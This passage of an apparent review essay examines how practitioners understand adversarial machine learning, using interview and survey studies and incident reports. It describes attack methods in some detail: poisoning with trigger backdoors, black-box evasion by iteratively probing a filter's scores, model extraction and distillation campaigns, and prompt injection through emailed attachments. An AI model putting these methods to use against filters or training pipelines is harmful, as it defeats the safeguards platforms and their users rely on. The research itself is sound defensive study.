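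The ranking by Kumar and colleagues also depends on how they divided up the attacks. Model inversion and membership inference both reveal something about the training data, and together they have seven votes, one more than model stealing. Backdoors often involve tampering with training data, and adding their four votes to poisoning's ten would give 14, about half of the total. Kumar and colleagues write that organisations care most about attacks that could breach privacy, which is hard to reconcile with their own count.

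Nor is the gap between first and second place large enough to mean much. Sixteen votes went to either poisoning or model stealing. If each of those voters had tossed a coin between the two, a split at least as uneven as ten to six would come up about 45% of the time:

2 × [C(16, 10) + C(16, 11) + … + C(16, 16)] / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.45.

Removing the one surplus vote from the published count, whichever it was, would still leave poisoning first and model stealing second.

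Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning drew so many practitioners' attention because they remembered what Twitter users had done to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A financial technology company that recommends products to its customers told them it was worried about an "inappropriate recommendation like attack on Tay". A remembered case makes an abstract attack much easier to picture. Anyone who has read about Tay can imagine their own product insulting customers, but few people could tell a comparable story about membership inference.

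This explanation is plausible, but the only evidence for it is one quotation, and the researchers themselves qualify it with "perhaps". The interviewers also worked for Microsoft, which may have brought Tay to mind. Still, a well-known case would help people recall an attack as well as recognize it, and people also named poisoning most often in answer to the later survey's open question. Poisoning ranked first in both studies, but the number of people who chose or named it differed because one study gave them a list of attacks.

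### Having heard of an attack, explaining it and applying it

"Awareness" can mean that a person has heard of an attack, could explain it, or considers it when thinking about their own system. The studies give very different figures for each.

Bieringer and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each attack, using a four-step scale. Participants could say they had never heard of it, had heard of it and could put it into context, had "dabbled in" it and could explain it in a five-minute talk, or were familiar with it and could write down the mathematics. Most of the 14 people who answered had heard of evasion, poisoning, membership inference and model stealing. Only one claimed to be familiar with any of the attacks, in this case evasion.

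The top step's figure of one in 14 underestimates how many people understood an attack, because an engineer can understand how false reports would corrupt the marketplace's filter without being able to write a formula for it. The "heard of" figures may be too high, because participants had read descriptions of three of the attacks during the interview and then had to remember what they had known before it.

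Three participants in the study by Mink and colleagues had come across adversarial machine learning at university. Each could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could concretely describe a defence for the data or the model.

People may know about attacks without applying them to their own systems. A data scientist who forecast sales told Mink and colleagues about podcasts on fake reviews and on people getting around image detection, but "not in the context of like my own work". Another interviewee, who worked in defence intelligence, said that data suppliers needed to be told such attacks were real, and that the suppliers would reply that they had once read a paper about them.

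By contrast, the participant who described sending 100,000 images had no formal knowledge of the field but had a specific attack on the company's own model in mind. So people don't all develop these kinds of awareness in the same order. A brief description of an attack can be enough for someone to see how it applies to their own system. After reading about the attacks, one participant in the whiteboard study marked places on his sketch where a competitor could "screw our labeled dataset" and where a customer might "ask a lot of questions to the API". He evidently knew his system well enough to find its weak points once prompted.

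The survey by Boenisch and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many people had acted on what they knew. For each attack, respondents could tick that they had implemented a way of preventing it, and only 10 to 20% did. (The paper's text describes this group as people who had implemented an attack, but the questionnaire option was clearly about prevention.) Of the 83 respondents, 54 considered it important or very important to secure their models, but these ratings had almost no relation to their awareness scores, with a correlation of 0.07.

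### Has awareness risen?

These figures all come from studies published by 2023, mostly about models that classify or predict. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from interviews with 25 people at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. All of them worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch for intrusions into company networks and respond to them, and all had experience with large language models. They included analysts, engineers, managers and three "red teamers", who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

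The researchers asked participants to design a workflow that used a language model and to say what could go wrong with it. They then presented five risks: invented answers, bias, declining performance over time, over-reliance and data leaks. They deliberately left out attack methods such as prompt injection and data poisoning, but participants kept raising these, so the researchers added a category for them. One red teamer said, "Most data now goes through an LLM, so that's where hackers go." Another participant rated the risk as high for publicly accessible models and lower for private ones.

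Thurner and colleagues say that "many" participants raised such attacks but give no exact number. Their category is also broad. It includes a misconfigured assistant that let a red teamer see colleagues' salaries, which is mainly an access control failure. The examples of attacks on models are prompt injection and poisoning, with no mention of extraction or membership inference. Participants also referred to demonstrations of both attacks, so remembering these cases may have helped them think of attacks, as remembering Tay may have in 2020.

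Comparing these results with the whiteboard study's would exaggerate the rise in practitioners' awareness, because these participants were security staff, who think about attackers for a living, and they had spent much of a long interview discussing what might go wrong with language models. The security personnel in the study by Kumar and colleagues make a fairer comparison. One security analyst in that study said that the organisation's main worries were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that AML "looks futuristic". By 2025 and 2026, people in similar jobs were bringing up attacks on language models without being asked. Part of the difference may come from selecting participants with hands-on experience, but awareness of prompt injection and poisoning has very probably risen among security staff.

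The recent evidence is much weaker for the people who build models. In their small 2026 survey, Kakkad and colleagues asked directly about AML, so the results can't show which attacks people would have thought of on their own. Neither of the two 2026 papers repeats the older open questions with data scientists and machine learning engineers. These practitioners may well have learned about prompt injection since those questions were asked, as language models have spread through their work. But the rise of prompt injection doesn't show whether more of them would now think of a competitor copying a model through its public interface.

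## How do practitioners mix attacks on models with ordinary IT security?

When practitioners talk about attacks on models, they often describe a hacked server, a stolen password or malware. Bieringer and colleagues reported this in 2022, in what is now the best-known finding of this research. They wrote that adversarial machine learning (AML) and conventional IT security were "mingled" in participants' mental models, often without a clear boundary.

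The researchers added codes for this confusion only after a first pass through the transcripts. The final list has four codes: confusion between different attacks on models, confusion of adversarial machine learning (AML) with conventional security, vague concepts, and uncertainty about what "security" means. They don't report how many of the 15 participants received each code, so the evidence that the confusion occurs often is the remarks they quote. Most of those remarks seem to respond to the written descriptions of attacks, which didn't specify the attacker's route, and several participants chose one they knew from IT security.

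### One word with two meanings

The description of poisoning mentioned installing a "backdoor" without explaining the word. P11, who worked in business intelligence, understood it in the IT security sense. P11 said that "the only way to install a backdoor into our models" would be through "somewhat wicked" Python modules (ready-made code that programmers download and reuse). In P11's sketch, the word "backdoor" points to these modules.

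P11 was wrong about "only", because an attacker can also slip examples with a trigger into the training data. The engineers will then train the backdoor into the model themselves, even if every module they use is flawless. The knife seller with the green sticker never touches the marketplace's code, and a scan of that code would find nothing because the trigger exists only in the numbers the model has learned.

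But P11 was right that downloaded code is dangerous, and later research on model files supports this. Many Python programs save models in a format called pickle, which can run hidden commands as soon as someone loads the file. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes how attackers can upload such files to model hubs, public sites where engineers download trained models and tend to trust well-known contributors. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines a setting that, when turned on by the user, lets a downloaded model run its own code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports previously unknown vulnerabilities in loading mechanisms advertised as secure.

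An engineer who downloads a model therefore has to worry about both kinds of backdoor. A file format that can't run code protects against hidden commands, but it wouldn't remove a trigger in the model's learned numbers.

Researchers' own terms can add to the confusion. *Models Are Codes* uses "code poisoning" for malware in model files, even though the attack doesn't involve tampering with training data. Grosse and colleagues note that the Microsoft study lists "model stealing" and "model extraction" as separate attacks. They dropped the distinction in their own survey to avoid confusing respondents.

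The word "adversarial" causes similar confusion. Some of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed thought AML meant generative adversarial networks. These resemble evasion because one network keeps adjusting its output until the other, a classifier, accepts it. But there is no attacker, since both networks belong to the same engineers, who want better images.

Mink and colleagues could detect such a mix-up because they asked participants to explain what they knew. The same people could have counted as familiar with AML in a survey that only offered a box to tick, so some survey figures on awareness may be too high.

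The survey by Kakkad and colleagues may show the same problem. Eight of their respondents had experience with neural networks. Only one had worked with generative adversarial networks, but four thought these had security vulnerabilities. Four also saw problems in convolutional networks, a common type for images, which seven had used. The researchers suggest that generative adversarial networks may worry people because of their complexity or known vulnerabilities. The name alone might also make people suspicious.

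### A loss without a method

P6, who also worked in business intelligence, was "very much concerned" about the company's models and training data, and said that "if people steal that would be bad". P6 mentioned what the company would lose but not how a thief would take it. Applied to the marketplace, the remark would cover both a thief who signs in with an engineer's password and a competitor who sends in fifty thousand photos to copy the model.

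P6 had attended lectures on security and studied some AML, and may well have known several methods without listing them. A single remark is weak evidence of how much a participant knows. For example, P9 said that the company could put its models on Android phones but didn't want anybody to steal them, which on its own sounds much like P6's remark. The worry is reasonable, since the phone's owner would have the model file. But P9 also described sending in 100,000 images and training a copy on the results, so P9 evidently knew of more than one way to steal a model.

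Written answers are even harder to interpret because nobody can ask a follow-up question. Grosse and colleagues counted 52 references to data in answers to their first question. Of these, 17 were general mentions of data security and 11 were about data leaks, without further detail.

Sometimes the missing method does lead to a mistake. A data scientist who worked on financial forecasts and faulty car parts told Mink and colleagues that the main issue was to keep the data from leaking, and that there was nothing specific to models. This person was thinking of stored data, but a model's answers can also reveal something about its training data, even if nobody gets into the storage. Someone who overlooks this may secure the stored data carefully and then give the public unlimited access to a model trained on it.

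### "Only if you break in"

Three participants in the study by Bieringer and colleagues thought that an attacker would first have to get past the company's conventional security. Each was talking about a different attack:

- P20, at a healthcare company, said that evasion "would require someone to exactly know how we deploy", where the company deployed its models, and "which keys we use".
- P18, at the same company, thought that membership inference was possible "only if you break in", log in to the company's computer and manipulate data.
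- P12, in retail, said that to poison a model "you would have to get through the Google cloud infrastructure".

P18 and P20 may have had the same system in mind, so their answers aren't fully independent.

P20 treated permission to use the system and knowledge of its internals as a single barrier. The keys P20 mentioned were probably cryptographic keys or access tokens, which control who can send anything to the model. If only the staff of a few hospitals have them, an outsider needs a key before trying an evasion. But someone who already has a key, such as a dishonest customer, can try one without knowing how or where the model runs.

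P18's answer is further from the described attack. An intruder logged in to the right computer could open the training data and would not need to infer anything from the model's answers. The described attack doesn't involve manipulating data either, so P18 seems to have been picturing a general hack.

Bieringer and colleagues point out that the attacker in P12's case would work through data that users upload. If the company trained on these uploads, bad data could pass through its cloud service into the training set even with every security control working properly. P12 would be right if the company trained only on data that its own staff had collected and stored there. P12 had reported attending lectures on AML, so lectures don't necessarily prevent this belief. P12 also seemed to think that poisoning affects only neural networks, although attackers can poison simpler models too.

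For these three, the study doesn't say who could send inputs to the model or add to its training data. Mink and colleagues give more detail about P15, an engineer with two years of experience who worked for a data science contractor that made its models available through an exposed API. P15 was somewhat concerned about adversarial examples, but thought that "it can only happen on the backend of our company", if someone got in so deep that they could also modify the company's data. P15 saw little reason to worry for the time being, because getting that far would be difficult and an intruder who managed it would cause bigger problems anyway.

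An attacker doesn't need control of the backend to use adversarial examples, because an adversarial example is an input and P15's company had built an interface for receiving inputs. If attackers did need that control, P15's reasoning would be sensible, since an intruder who had it could change the model's answers directly and would hardly bother with adversarial examples.

The marketplace example shows why black-box access is enough. Suppose the site blocks any photo that scores above 0.5 for "forbidden", and the picture of the flick knife scores 0.91. The seller uploads it again with a different background, and the score doesn't change. The score falls to 0.78 when the knife is at an angle, so the seller keeps the angle and tries another change. Eventually a version scores 0.46 and the site accepts it.

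A break-in would speed up the search, but the seller only needs to send photos and read the scores. If the site showed only the verdict, the seller would learn less from each upload and would probably need more uploads.

The marketplace's conventional protections all work during this attack. The seller logs in with a valid password, and the photo travels over an encrypted connection and reaches the server exactly as the seller made it. Nobody touches the database, and the software has no flaw to patch. The access logs show a customer uploading photos, so someone who pictures every attack as a break-in would conclude from them that nothing had happened.

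One respondent to the survey by Grosse and colleagues had seen users work around the company's abuse and spam filters without needing to break in. The users tried different comments to find out what triggered the filters, then shared what they had learned so that others could get past them.

Mink and colleagues conclude that P15's system was "unknowingly vulnerable". They didn't test the system, and they don't say who could use the API or what an attacker would gain by fooling the models. P15 was wrong about what the attack requires, but the danger to the company is unknown.

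Explaining AML doesn't automatically correct this belief. Towards the end of their interviews, Mink and colleagues gave participants a definition and several examples. Some participants then developed misconceptions about what an attacker needs and which defences work, and only a detailed discussion cleared these up. Surveys in which people rate an attack after reading a sentence or two about it don't allow for that discussion, so some respondents are probably rating a different attack from the one the researchers meant.

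The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many people reason this way. Of the forty-nine respondents who explained why they found evasion irrelevant, eleven said an attacker couldn't get at the data and four said their organisation had a defence. One of these four listed defences including multi-factor access, role-based access controls, logging and encryption, and thought they would limit an attacker's chances of altering data. Another respondent, who worked with podcasts, argued that an attacker would have to corrupt the audio at several distributors.

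Both these respondents seem to have pictured someone tampering with existing files, but a podcaster could alter the audio before sending it to any distributor. The researchers' terminology may contribute to the respondents' picture, because they often call the inputs of a trained model "test data", which an engineer may take to mean a file in the company's storage.

Some of the 11 were probably right about their own systems. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares the assumptions in published attacks with practitioners' answers about how they use AI. It found that access to models and training data was often limited in practice, and that research on black-box evasion and model stealing assumed impractically large numbers of queries. "They would have to break in" may be accurate for a model that takes inputs only from a company's own sensors,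 but it doesn't describe evasion in general, and P15 said it about a model with an exposed interface.

### The wrong attack, or no attack at all

Practitioners also confuse attacks on models with one another. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, five of the replies about evasion discussed training data, such as "training data is usually high quality". That would make sense as a reply about poisoning, but evasion happens after training, and a model trained on excellent data can still misjudge an altered photo. Similarly, the respondent who had seen users probing the spam filters mentioned this in an answer about membership inference, although the users wanted to get past the filters, not to find out what was in the training data.

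P9 may also have confused evasion with poisoning. P9's company let people upload images, and some might "try to get around something". P9 had not seen much of that and concluded that poisoning was "not really a concern". Getting an image past a filter is evasion. It would also be poisoning if the company later trained on the uploads, as the marketplace does with reported photos, but it is unclear from P9's remark whether the company did so.

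These mix-ups can lead practitioners to defend the wrong part of the system. An engineer who thinks of evasion as a problem with training data will clean the data, see accuracy improve, and wrongly conclude that the problem is solved.

Grosse and colleagues also found that practitioners confused security with safety. In the paper's terms, an attacker causes a security failure, whereas a safety failure happens without one. Six replies treated evasion as relevant but not as a security issue. One suggested that "it may be a case of overfitting", meaning that a model has learned its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones.

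This is partly right. If the marketplace's filter misses a knife because the photo is dark, it makes the same error whether the seller had a broken lamp or dimmed the light on purpose. Better training might fix both cases. But the cases differ in how often the error will happen. Suppose the filter misses one knife photo in a thousand. With honest sellers, this error rate is a good guide to the harm. But a dishonest seller who finds the one photo that gets past the filter can use it every day, so the average error rate is no longer a good guide to the risk.

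The same confusion makes it harder to count real attacks. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents whether their AI systems had ever been circumvented, and classified five of the descriptions as attacks on machine learning. Three of the five were evasion attacks, but two of those involved autonomous vehicles, and the respondents who described them doubted that anyone had acted intentionally.

Other respondents easily distinguished attacks from accidents. One wrote that something resembling poisoning had made a malware detector worse, because one malware family was over-represented in the data. The respondent blamed a badly configured filter, not an attacker.

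People also confuse security with safety outside machine learning. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary computer users didn't distinguish system failures from outside attacks. The earlier researchers considered this an acceptable simplification for consumers, but it is less acceptable for people who have to decide whether to fix a model or look for an attacker.

### Are the two ideas interchangeable?

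Despite this mixing, Bieringer and colleagues concluded that their participants did not use AML and conventional security interchangeably. They based this partly on how often codes with similar meanings occurred together. For example, "model stealing" and "code breach" both concern the loss of a model. The table shows three such pairs, with the overlap expected if the two codes occurred independently.

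| AML code | Count | Conventional code | Count | Together | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stealing | 6 | Code breach | 7 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Membership inference | 3 | Data breach | 11 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Attacks on availability | 2 | Denial of service | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column is based on the assumption that each count is a number of participants. If one code applies to *a* of the 15 participants and an unrelated code applies to *b*, both would apply to *ab*/15 participants on average. For membership inference and data breach, this is 3 × 11 / 15 = 2.2.

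The first pair overlaps far more than chance would predict. If six participants had mentioned model stealing and seven had mentioned a code breach independently of each other, the probability that all six would be among the seven is

C(7, 6) / C(15, 6) = 7 / 5005 ≈ 0.0014,

or about one in 700. For the other two pairs, the overlap is about what chance would produce. Eleven participants brought up data breaches, so almost any group of three participants would include two or so of them. The overlap of two is therefore no evidence that participants connected membership inference with data breaches, and no evidence that they kept them apart.

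These calculations are approximate because the paper gives numbers of participants for data breach and membership inference, but for the other codes the numbers may be of passages. The count of three for membership inference is also surprisingly low, since the interviewers asked participants to consider a description of that attack. The coders presumably didn't apply the code to every mention of it.

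Even with perfect counts, co-occurrence is a poor test of whether people treat two ideas as interchangeable. People who know two words for the same thing often use only one, so someone who says "sofa" may never say "couch" in the same conversation. Low overlap could therefore come from people who see no difference between two ideas, as well as from people who see a clear one.

A high overlap is ambiguous too, because it can result from vague wording. If a participant says that it would be bad if people stole the models, a coder can't tell which kind of theft they mean and may reasonably apply both codes. A participant who carefully describes both kinds of theft in different parts of an interview would also get both codes. P9 talked about models on phones and about using 100,000 images to copy a model, so P9 might count as evidence of mixing despite describing two separate routes.

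The counts show only that when these participants talked about losing a model, they tended to mention extraction and ordinary theft together. Their attitudes are better evidence that they saw a difference, since they took conventional threats for granted but often doubted that anyone would attack a model. One respondent to the later survey by Grosse and colleagues wrote that traditional attacks also apply to AI and still seem more common than evasion or poisoning. This person named conventional threats because they seemed more pressing, not out of confusion.

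Several participants in Mink and colleagues' study assumed that machine learning and security were unrelated, and one called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". This belief could lead people to mix attacks on models with ordinary IT attacks, even though it seems to keep the two apart. Someone who thinks security concerns only servers, passwords and networks can draw only on attacks against those when imagining an attack on a model. This may be why P15 brought up the backend.

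### Do newer studies find the same thing?

Recent papers mostly repeat the finding or study a closely related question. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, writes that people distinguish poorly between machine learning security and general IT security, and may therefore overestimate established protections. Appel bases this on a review of earlier literature and adds no new interviews.

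Kakkad and colleagues also quote the finding, and some of the answers they collected fit it. Asked about vulnerabilities in machine learning models, one professional mentioned embedded devices that attackers could reverse engineer, which the researchers took as a reference to the devices' encryption. Two others thought companies could avoid attacks by following basic security hygiene, and a fourth wanted to encrypt data so that nobody could tamper with it. On the marketplace, encryption might stop someone from changing a stored report, but it wouldn't stop someone from submitting a false one.

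However, the researchers had asked how to enforce good "privacy and security hygiene", so answers about hygiene are not surprising. Some answers also point the other way. Five of the eight respondents with experience of neural networks thought an attacker might poison the training data by sending the model a large amount of malicious data, which doesn't require a break-in. The survey had only 12 respondents, most of whom had worked in security, so it can neither confirm nor refute the older result.

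In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) examined the methods companies use to search for threats. One of the most common is STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme that sorts threats into six types, such as tampering and information disclosure. The researchers argue that general methods like STRIDE are not enough for systems with generative AI. They tried three more specialised methods on a small company's system, which uses language models to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and to write market reports. A customer could attempt prompt injection on this system just by emailing an attachment with hidden instructions for the model.

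Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. They had already read a report listing the threats each method had found, so their ratings can't show whether they would have thought of a break-in first. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents, but the interviews were about how they notice and deal with product risks in general.

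The term "AI security" has become ambiguous. The founder of an Australian company that teaches cybersecurity staff about AI writes in *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* that AI security became a huge topic in 2026, but that the term often doesn't refer to what earlier researchers meant by it. A practitioner who says their company takes AI security seriously could now mean almost anything from adversarial examples to the passwords of its AI agents.

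Language models could lead practitioners to separate attacks on models from ordinary IT security more clearly, or to mix the two more. Anyone can try to trick a chatbot by typing into it, and people who have done so may more easily believe that attackers don't have to break in. But the damage from a successful trick depends heavily on what the company lets the system do. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues list excessive freedom to act among the risks of language models, and an engineer who reduces that risk by restricting the model's permissions is using access control, an ordinary security measure, against an attack on a model.

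## Why do many practitioners believe their models are safe?

Practitioners can know how an attack on a model works and still not expect one. Some assume that the attacker would have to break in first, but many have other reasons for feeling safe. In the whiteboard study by Bieringer and colleagues, seven of the 15 participants doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability, four said that protecting the model was someone else's job, and nine thought that techniques they already used worked as defences. Some participants gave more than one reason.

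Participants talked about conventional IT security differently. P9 worried about server passwords because "anybody can reverse-engineer or sniff it", without asking who would want to, but dismissed poisoning because the company hadn't observed much of it.

These beliefs may well affect how much companies do to protect their systems. In the survey of 139 people by Grosse and colleagues, respondents who thought an attack on their AI systems was more likely also reported more protective measures (*p* = 0.013). These were general measures, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. The measures could also affect the beliefs, since a team that writes an incident response plan has to think about incidents.

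### Nobody would bother

P1, who worked in human resources, had "a hard time imagining" what an attacker might gain. P20, who worked in healthcare, was "not sure what the benefit is" of fooling the company's model.

Both seem to have pictured an outsider who attacks for the sake of attacking. But the people with the most to gain from a wrong answer are often the model's ordinary users. The knife seller on the marketplace, for example, just wants to sell knives. A respondent to the survey by Grosse and colleagues described a similar case in P1's field, where "users spam to optimize their strategy for job search". Bieringer and colleagues don't say whether P1's system dealt with job applicants, so P1 may have been right about that model.

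The table compares how often survey respondents cited this doubt and other reasons for finding an attack irrelevant. Each count is the number of replies in which both coders found that reason.

| Attack | People who gave a reason | Attacker has no access | Doesn't apply to this use | Doubts about the attacker | Defence in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 51 | 14 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Evasion | 49 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
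| Membership inference | 45 | 3 | 10 | 3 | none listed |
| Model extraction | 40 | 7 | 13 | 3 | none listed |

Only 21 of these replies expressed doubts about the attacker. More respondents cited facts about their own systems, and some of those arguments are good. One respondent's training data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself, so outsiders had little chance to interfere. Nine people dismissed membership inference because their data wasn't sensitive, and one of them pointed out that it was public. Three dismissed extraction because they replaced their models so often that a copy would soon be out of date.

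An engineer can find out where a model's training data comes from or who can query it, but a claim about what potential attackers want is much harder to check.

### What has happened so far

About half of the respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues (49.6%) rated the likelihood of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. The low expectations have some basis, because confirmed attacks on models are rare in the studies reviewed here.

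When asked about the past, 24 of the 139 said that someone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. Eight of them had seen this happen more than four times. Their descriptions break down as follows:

- attacks on machine learning: 5
- data breaches: 6
- other conventional incidents, such as outsiders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency: 4
- answers that were missing or too vague to classify: 9

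Two of the five attacks on machine learning were the errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents themselves doubted were intentional. The other three were the job seekers, a vague report of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs", and a case of sabotage. In the sabotage case, a partner company's employees were assigned to label training data, but they felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work. An engineer who thinks only of hackers and competitors would not have considered these employees.

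At least three respondents, or 2% of the sample, had therefore seen a fairly clear attack on a model. If all nine unclear answers were also about such attacks, and the two vehicle cases were deliberate, the total would be 14, or 10%. Even that range may understate the risk to an exposed system, because up to 35 respondents were academics without industry experience and others worked on models that outsiders could hardly reach. If only a quarter of the sample had worked on exposed systems, the original five cases would be about one in seven of that group.

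*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 practitioners, supports this reading of low incident numbers. It found that all six attacks it examined were relevant in practice, although many companies don't give outsiders the access that researchers assume. An attack may therefore be rare overall because few systems are open to it, so its rarity is little reassurance to the owner of a system that is open to it.

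Practitioners may also have missed attacks. P9's argument that the company hadn't observed much poisoning depends on how likely it was to notice. Suppose an engineer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody is attacking the model. If the company would detect 90% of such attacks and detects nothing, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If it would detect only 10% of them, the chance falls to

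(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%,

and the engineer has learned almost nothing.

One participant in the whiteboard study, P10, did look for misuse and found it. P10, who worked in cybersecurity, told Bieringer and colleagues about "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI or the processes". P10 had seen many intentional circumventions but no "systematic scientific approaches to crime", and thought the criminals probably didn't know that adversarial machine learning existed. This is one person's account, and gaps in "the processes" may have nothing to do with a model, but it does show that such attacks can come from people who aren't experts.

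Few attacks are publicly documented, also. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 AI security incidents, drawn from earlier reports and newly collected ones. Published reports often left out crucial facts about the company and its application, which made the attackers' motives hard to study. Mink and colleagues mention a case with an obvious motive, in which attackers fooled the facial recognition system of the Chinese financial company Ant Group to impersonate its customers.

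*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) still describes the number of documented incidents as relatively small. It adds that attackers have not yet made large-scale use of attacks optimised against a particular model. However, the studies it cites for this are from 2023 and 2024, and extraction through an ordinary account doesn't require that kind of optimisation.

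The evidence on extraction changed in February 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to copy capabilities of Google's models through legitimate access. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce the Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English.

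Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described much larger campaigns against its model Claude. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and companies often do it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

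| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by AI agents |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek employees in a message to a US congressional committee, according to the online journal Just Security.

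These are accusations by competitors, and Anthropic uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips. It based its attributions on IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Still, three developers reported the same kind of activity within a month. The motive is also easy to understand, since copying a capability costs far less than developing it.

The implications for a small company with a model that spots faulty car parts are less clear. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that a competitor could target a custom model, such as one tuned for financial analysis, and Google (2026), which sells security services, expects other businesses with AI models to face extraction soon. An internal model with no outside users remains an unlikely target for extraction, but a model that customers pay to use through a public interface because it is accurate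 is a plausible one.

A recent evasion case resembles the marketplace example. In June 2025, Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* announced a lawsuit against the company behind CrushAI, an app that makes fake nude images of real people. Meta bans ads for such apps, but the news site Quartz cites research that found at least 8,010 CrushAI-related ads on Meta's platforms in the first two weeks of January 2025. Meta said in a statement, quoted by the television station KVIA, that the people behind such ads mainly wanted to make money and that some "use benign imagery" to get past its nudity detection.

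An ad with a harmless picture is a borderline case of evasion. The detector correctly finds no nudity in the picture, but the review system lets through an ad it should have blocked. Meta responded by training its systems to detect telltale phrases and emojis as well. The 8,010 ads include all those the researchers found, so the figure doesn't show how many used this trick.

### Someone else is responsible

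Four participants in the study by Bieringer and colleagues saw attacks on models as someone else's responsibility. P1 called machine learning security a "concern of the other teams". P3, at a healthcare company, thought the main vulnerability was probably that a client "would be compromised".

Mink and colleagues heard more often that defending models was someone else's job. When asked who should implement defences, freelancers named the security programmer, the web developers, "the security guys or the IT guys" and the owner of the company. One engineer said, "It's not my problem, actually". Another participant said that nobody cared about protecting the algorithms at the companies where they had worked. Only one of the 21 participants reported a team dedicated to attacks on models.

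Some practitioners took responsibility themselves instead of leaving it to others. A software engineer who classified survey participants had removed private information from the data without being asked, and two others said they personally cared or mentioned a "code of honor". But practitioners like these can only fix what they know about and have access to.

The security staff who were supposed to take over often expected suppliers to have dealt with security already. Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that many security analysts expected the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch, the standard software for building models, to be inherently secure against adversarial manipulation. The researchers suggest that analysts were used to conventional software, where they could assume that a library from Google or Facebook had gone through security testing. Others relied on cloud companies.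 One respondent, whose organisation bought machine learning as a service, expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms".

This affected most of the sample, since 16 of the 28 organisations built models with such frameworks, ten bought machine learning as a service, and only two built their systems from scratch. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not secure their machine learning systems. The engineers and analysts in these two studies worked for different organisations, but a company that employs both kinds of people could easily end up with nobody protecting the model.

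A framework can't fully secure a model because it trains whatever model the engineers ask for on whatever data they supply. The developers of PyTorch don't know that the marketplace turns user reports into training labels, and even a flawless version of PyTorch would train a model on false reports just as it would on honest ones. Only the marketplace's staff can decide to check more reports or ignore those from new accounts.

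Trust in a provider makes more sense when the provider also trains and runs the model. The customer then can't change the training data or the architecture, and the provider can watch for suspicious queries across many customers, as Google and Anthropic did. But both were protecting their own models, and Google Threat Intelligence Group tells organisations that offer a model as a service to monitor access to it themselves.

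European law also gives part of the responsibility to the company that offers the system. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The article applies from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The duty is narrow, and a copied photo filter would hardly count as a serious incident. But providers that must report incidents can't rely entirely on others to notice them.

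### The existing measures are enough

Nine of the 15 participants in the whiteboard study believed they had techniques in place that worked as defences. Thirteen mentioned a defence or mitigation during the interview. All of them named a conventional one, such as encryption, passwords or sandboxing (running a program where it can't affect anything else), and eight also mentioned something that makes attacks on a model harder.

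Many of those eight had introduced the measure for other reasons. P9, P15 and P18 had people check the system's work, but not to stop attackers. P10 and P16 did realise that human checks make an attack harder. P16 said the company would check data by hand and didn't "blindly trust feedback from the user". Practitioners also used explainable models, which show what an output was based on, and regular retraining mostly or partly for other purposes.

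Bieringer and colleagues didn't assess how well any of these measures worked, so their study can't show how many of the nine were wrong. The marketplace example suggests what each measure could achieve.

Suppose human reviewers check one report in 25, and a group of sellers files 50 false reports about a rival's garden shears. The reviewers will see about two of them and may take them for honest mistakes. The rest go into the training data. Review works much better if staff check every report that could change how the model treats a whole category, but someone who set up the review to handle appeals would have no reason to organise it that way.

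P14's company collected inputs the model was unsure about and used them to train a second version. This retraining could help against evasion. For example, the system would collect a knife photo that barely passes with a score of 0.46, and training on it with the right label would teach the next version to recognise the trick. But attackers can also manipulate retraining by deliberately producing inputs the model is unsure about. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 how an adversary who controlled 1% of the training messages for the spam filter SpamBayes could make it useless. They also showed how to make it block particular emails the victim wanted to receive.

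An explanation tool, which highlights the parts of a photo that most affect the filter's output, could reveal that the filter relies on a green sticker and ignores the knife. But someone would have to examine a photo with the sticker, and those are rare.

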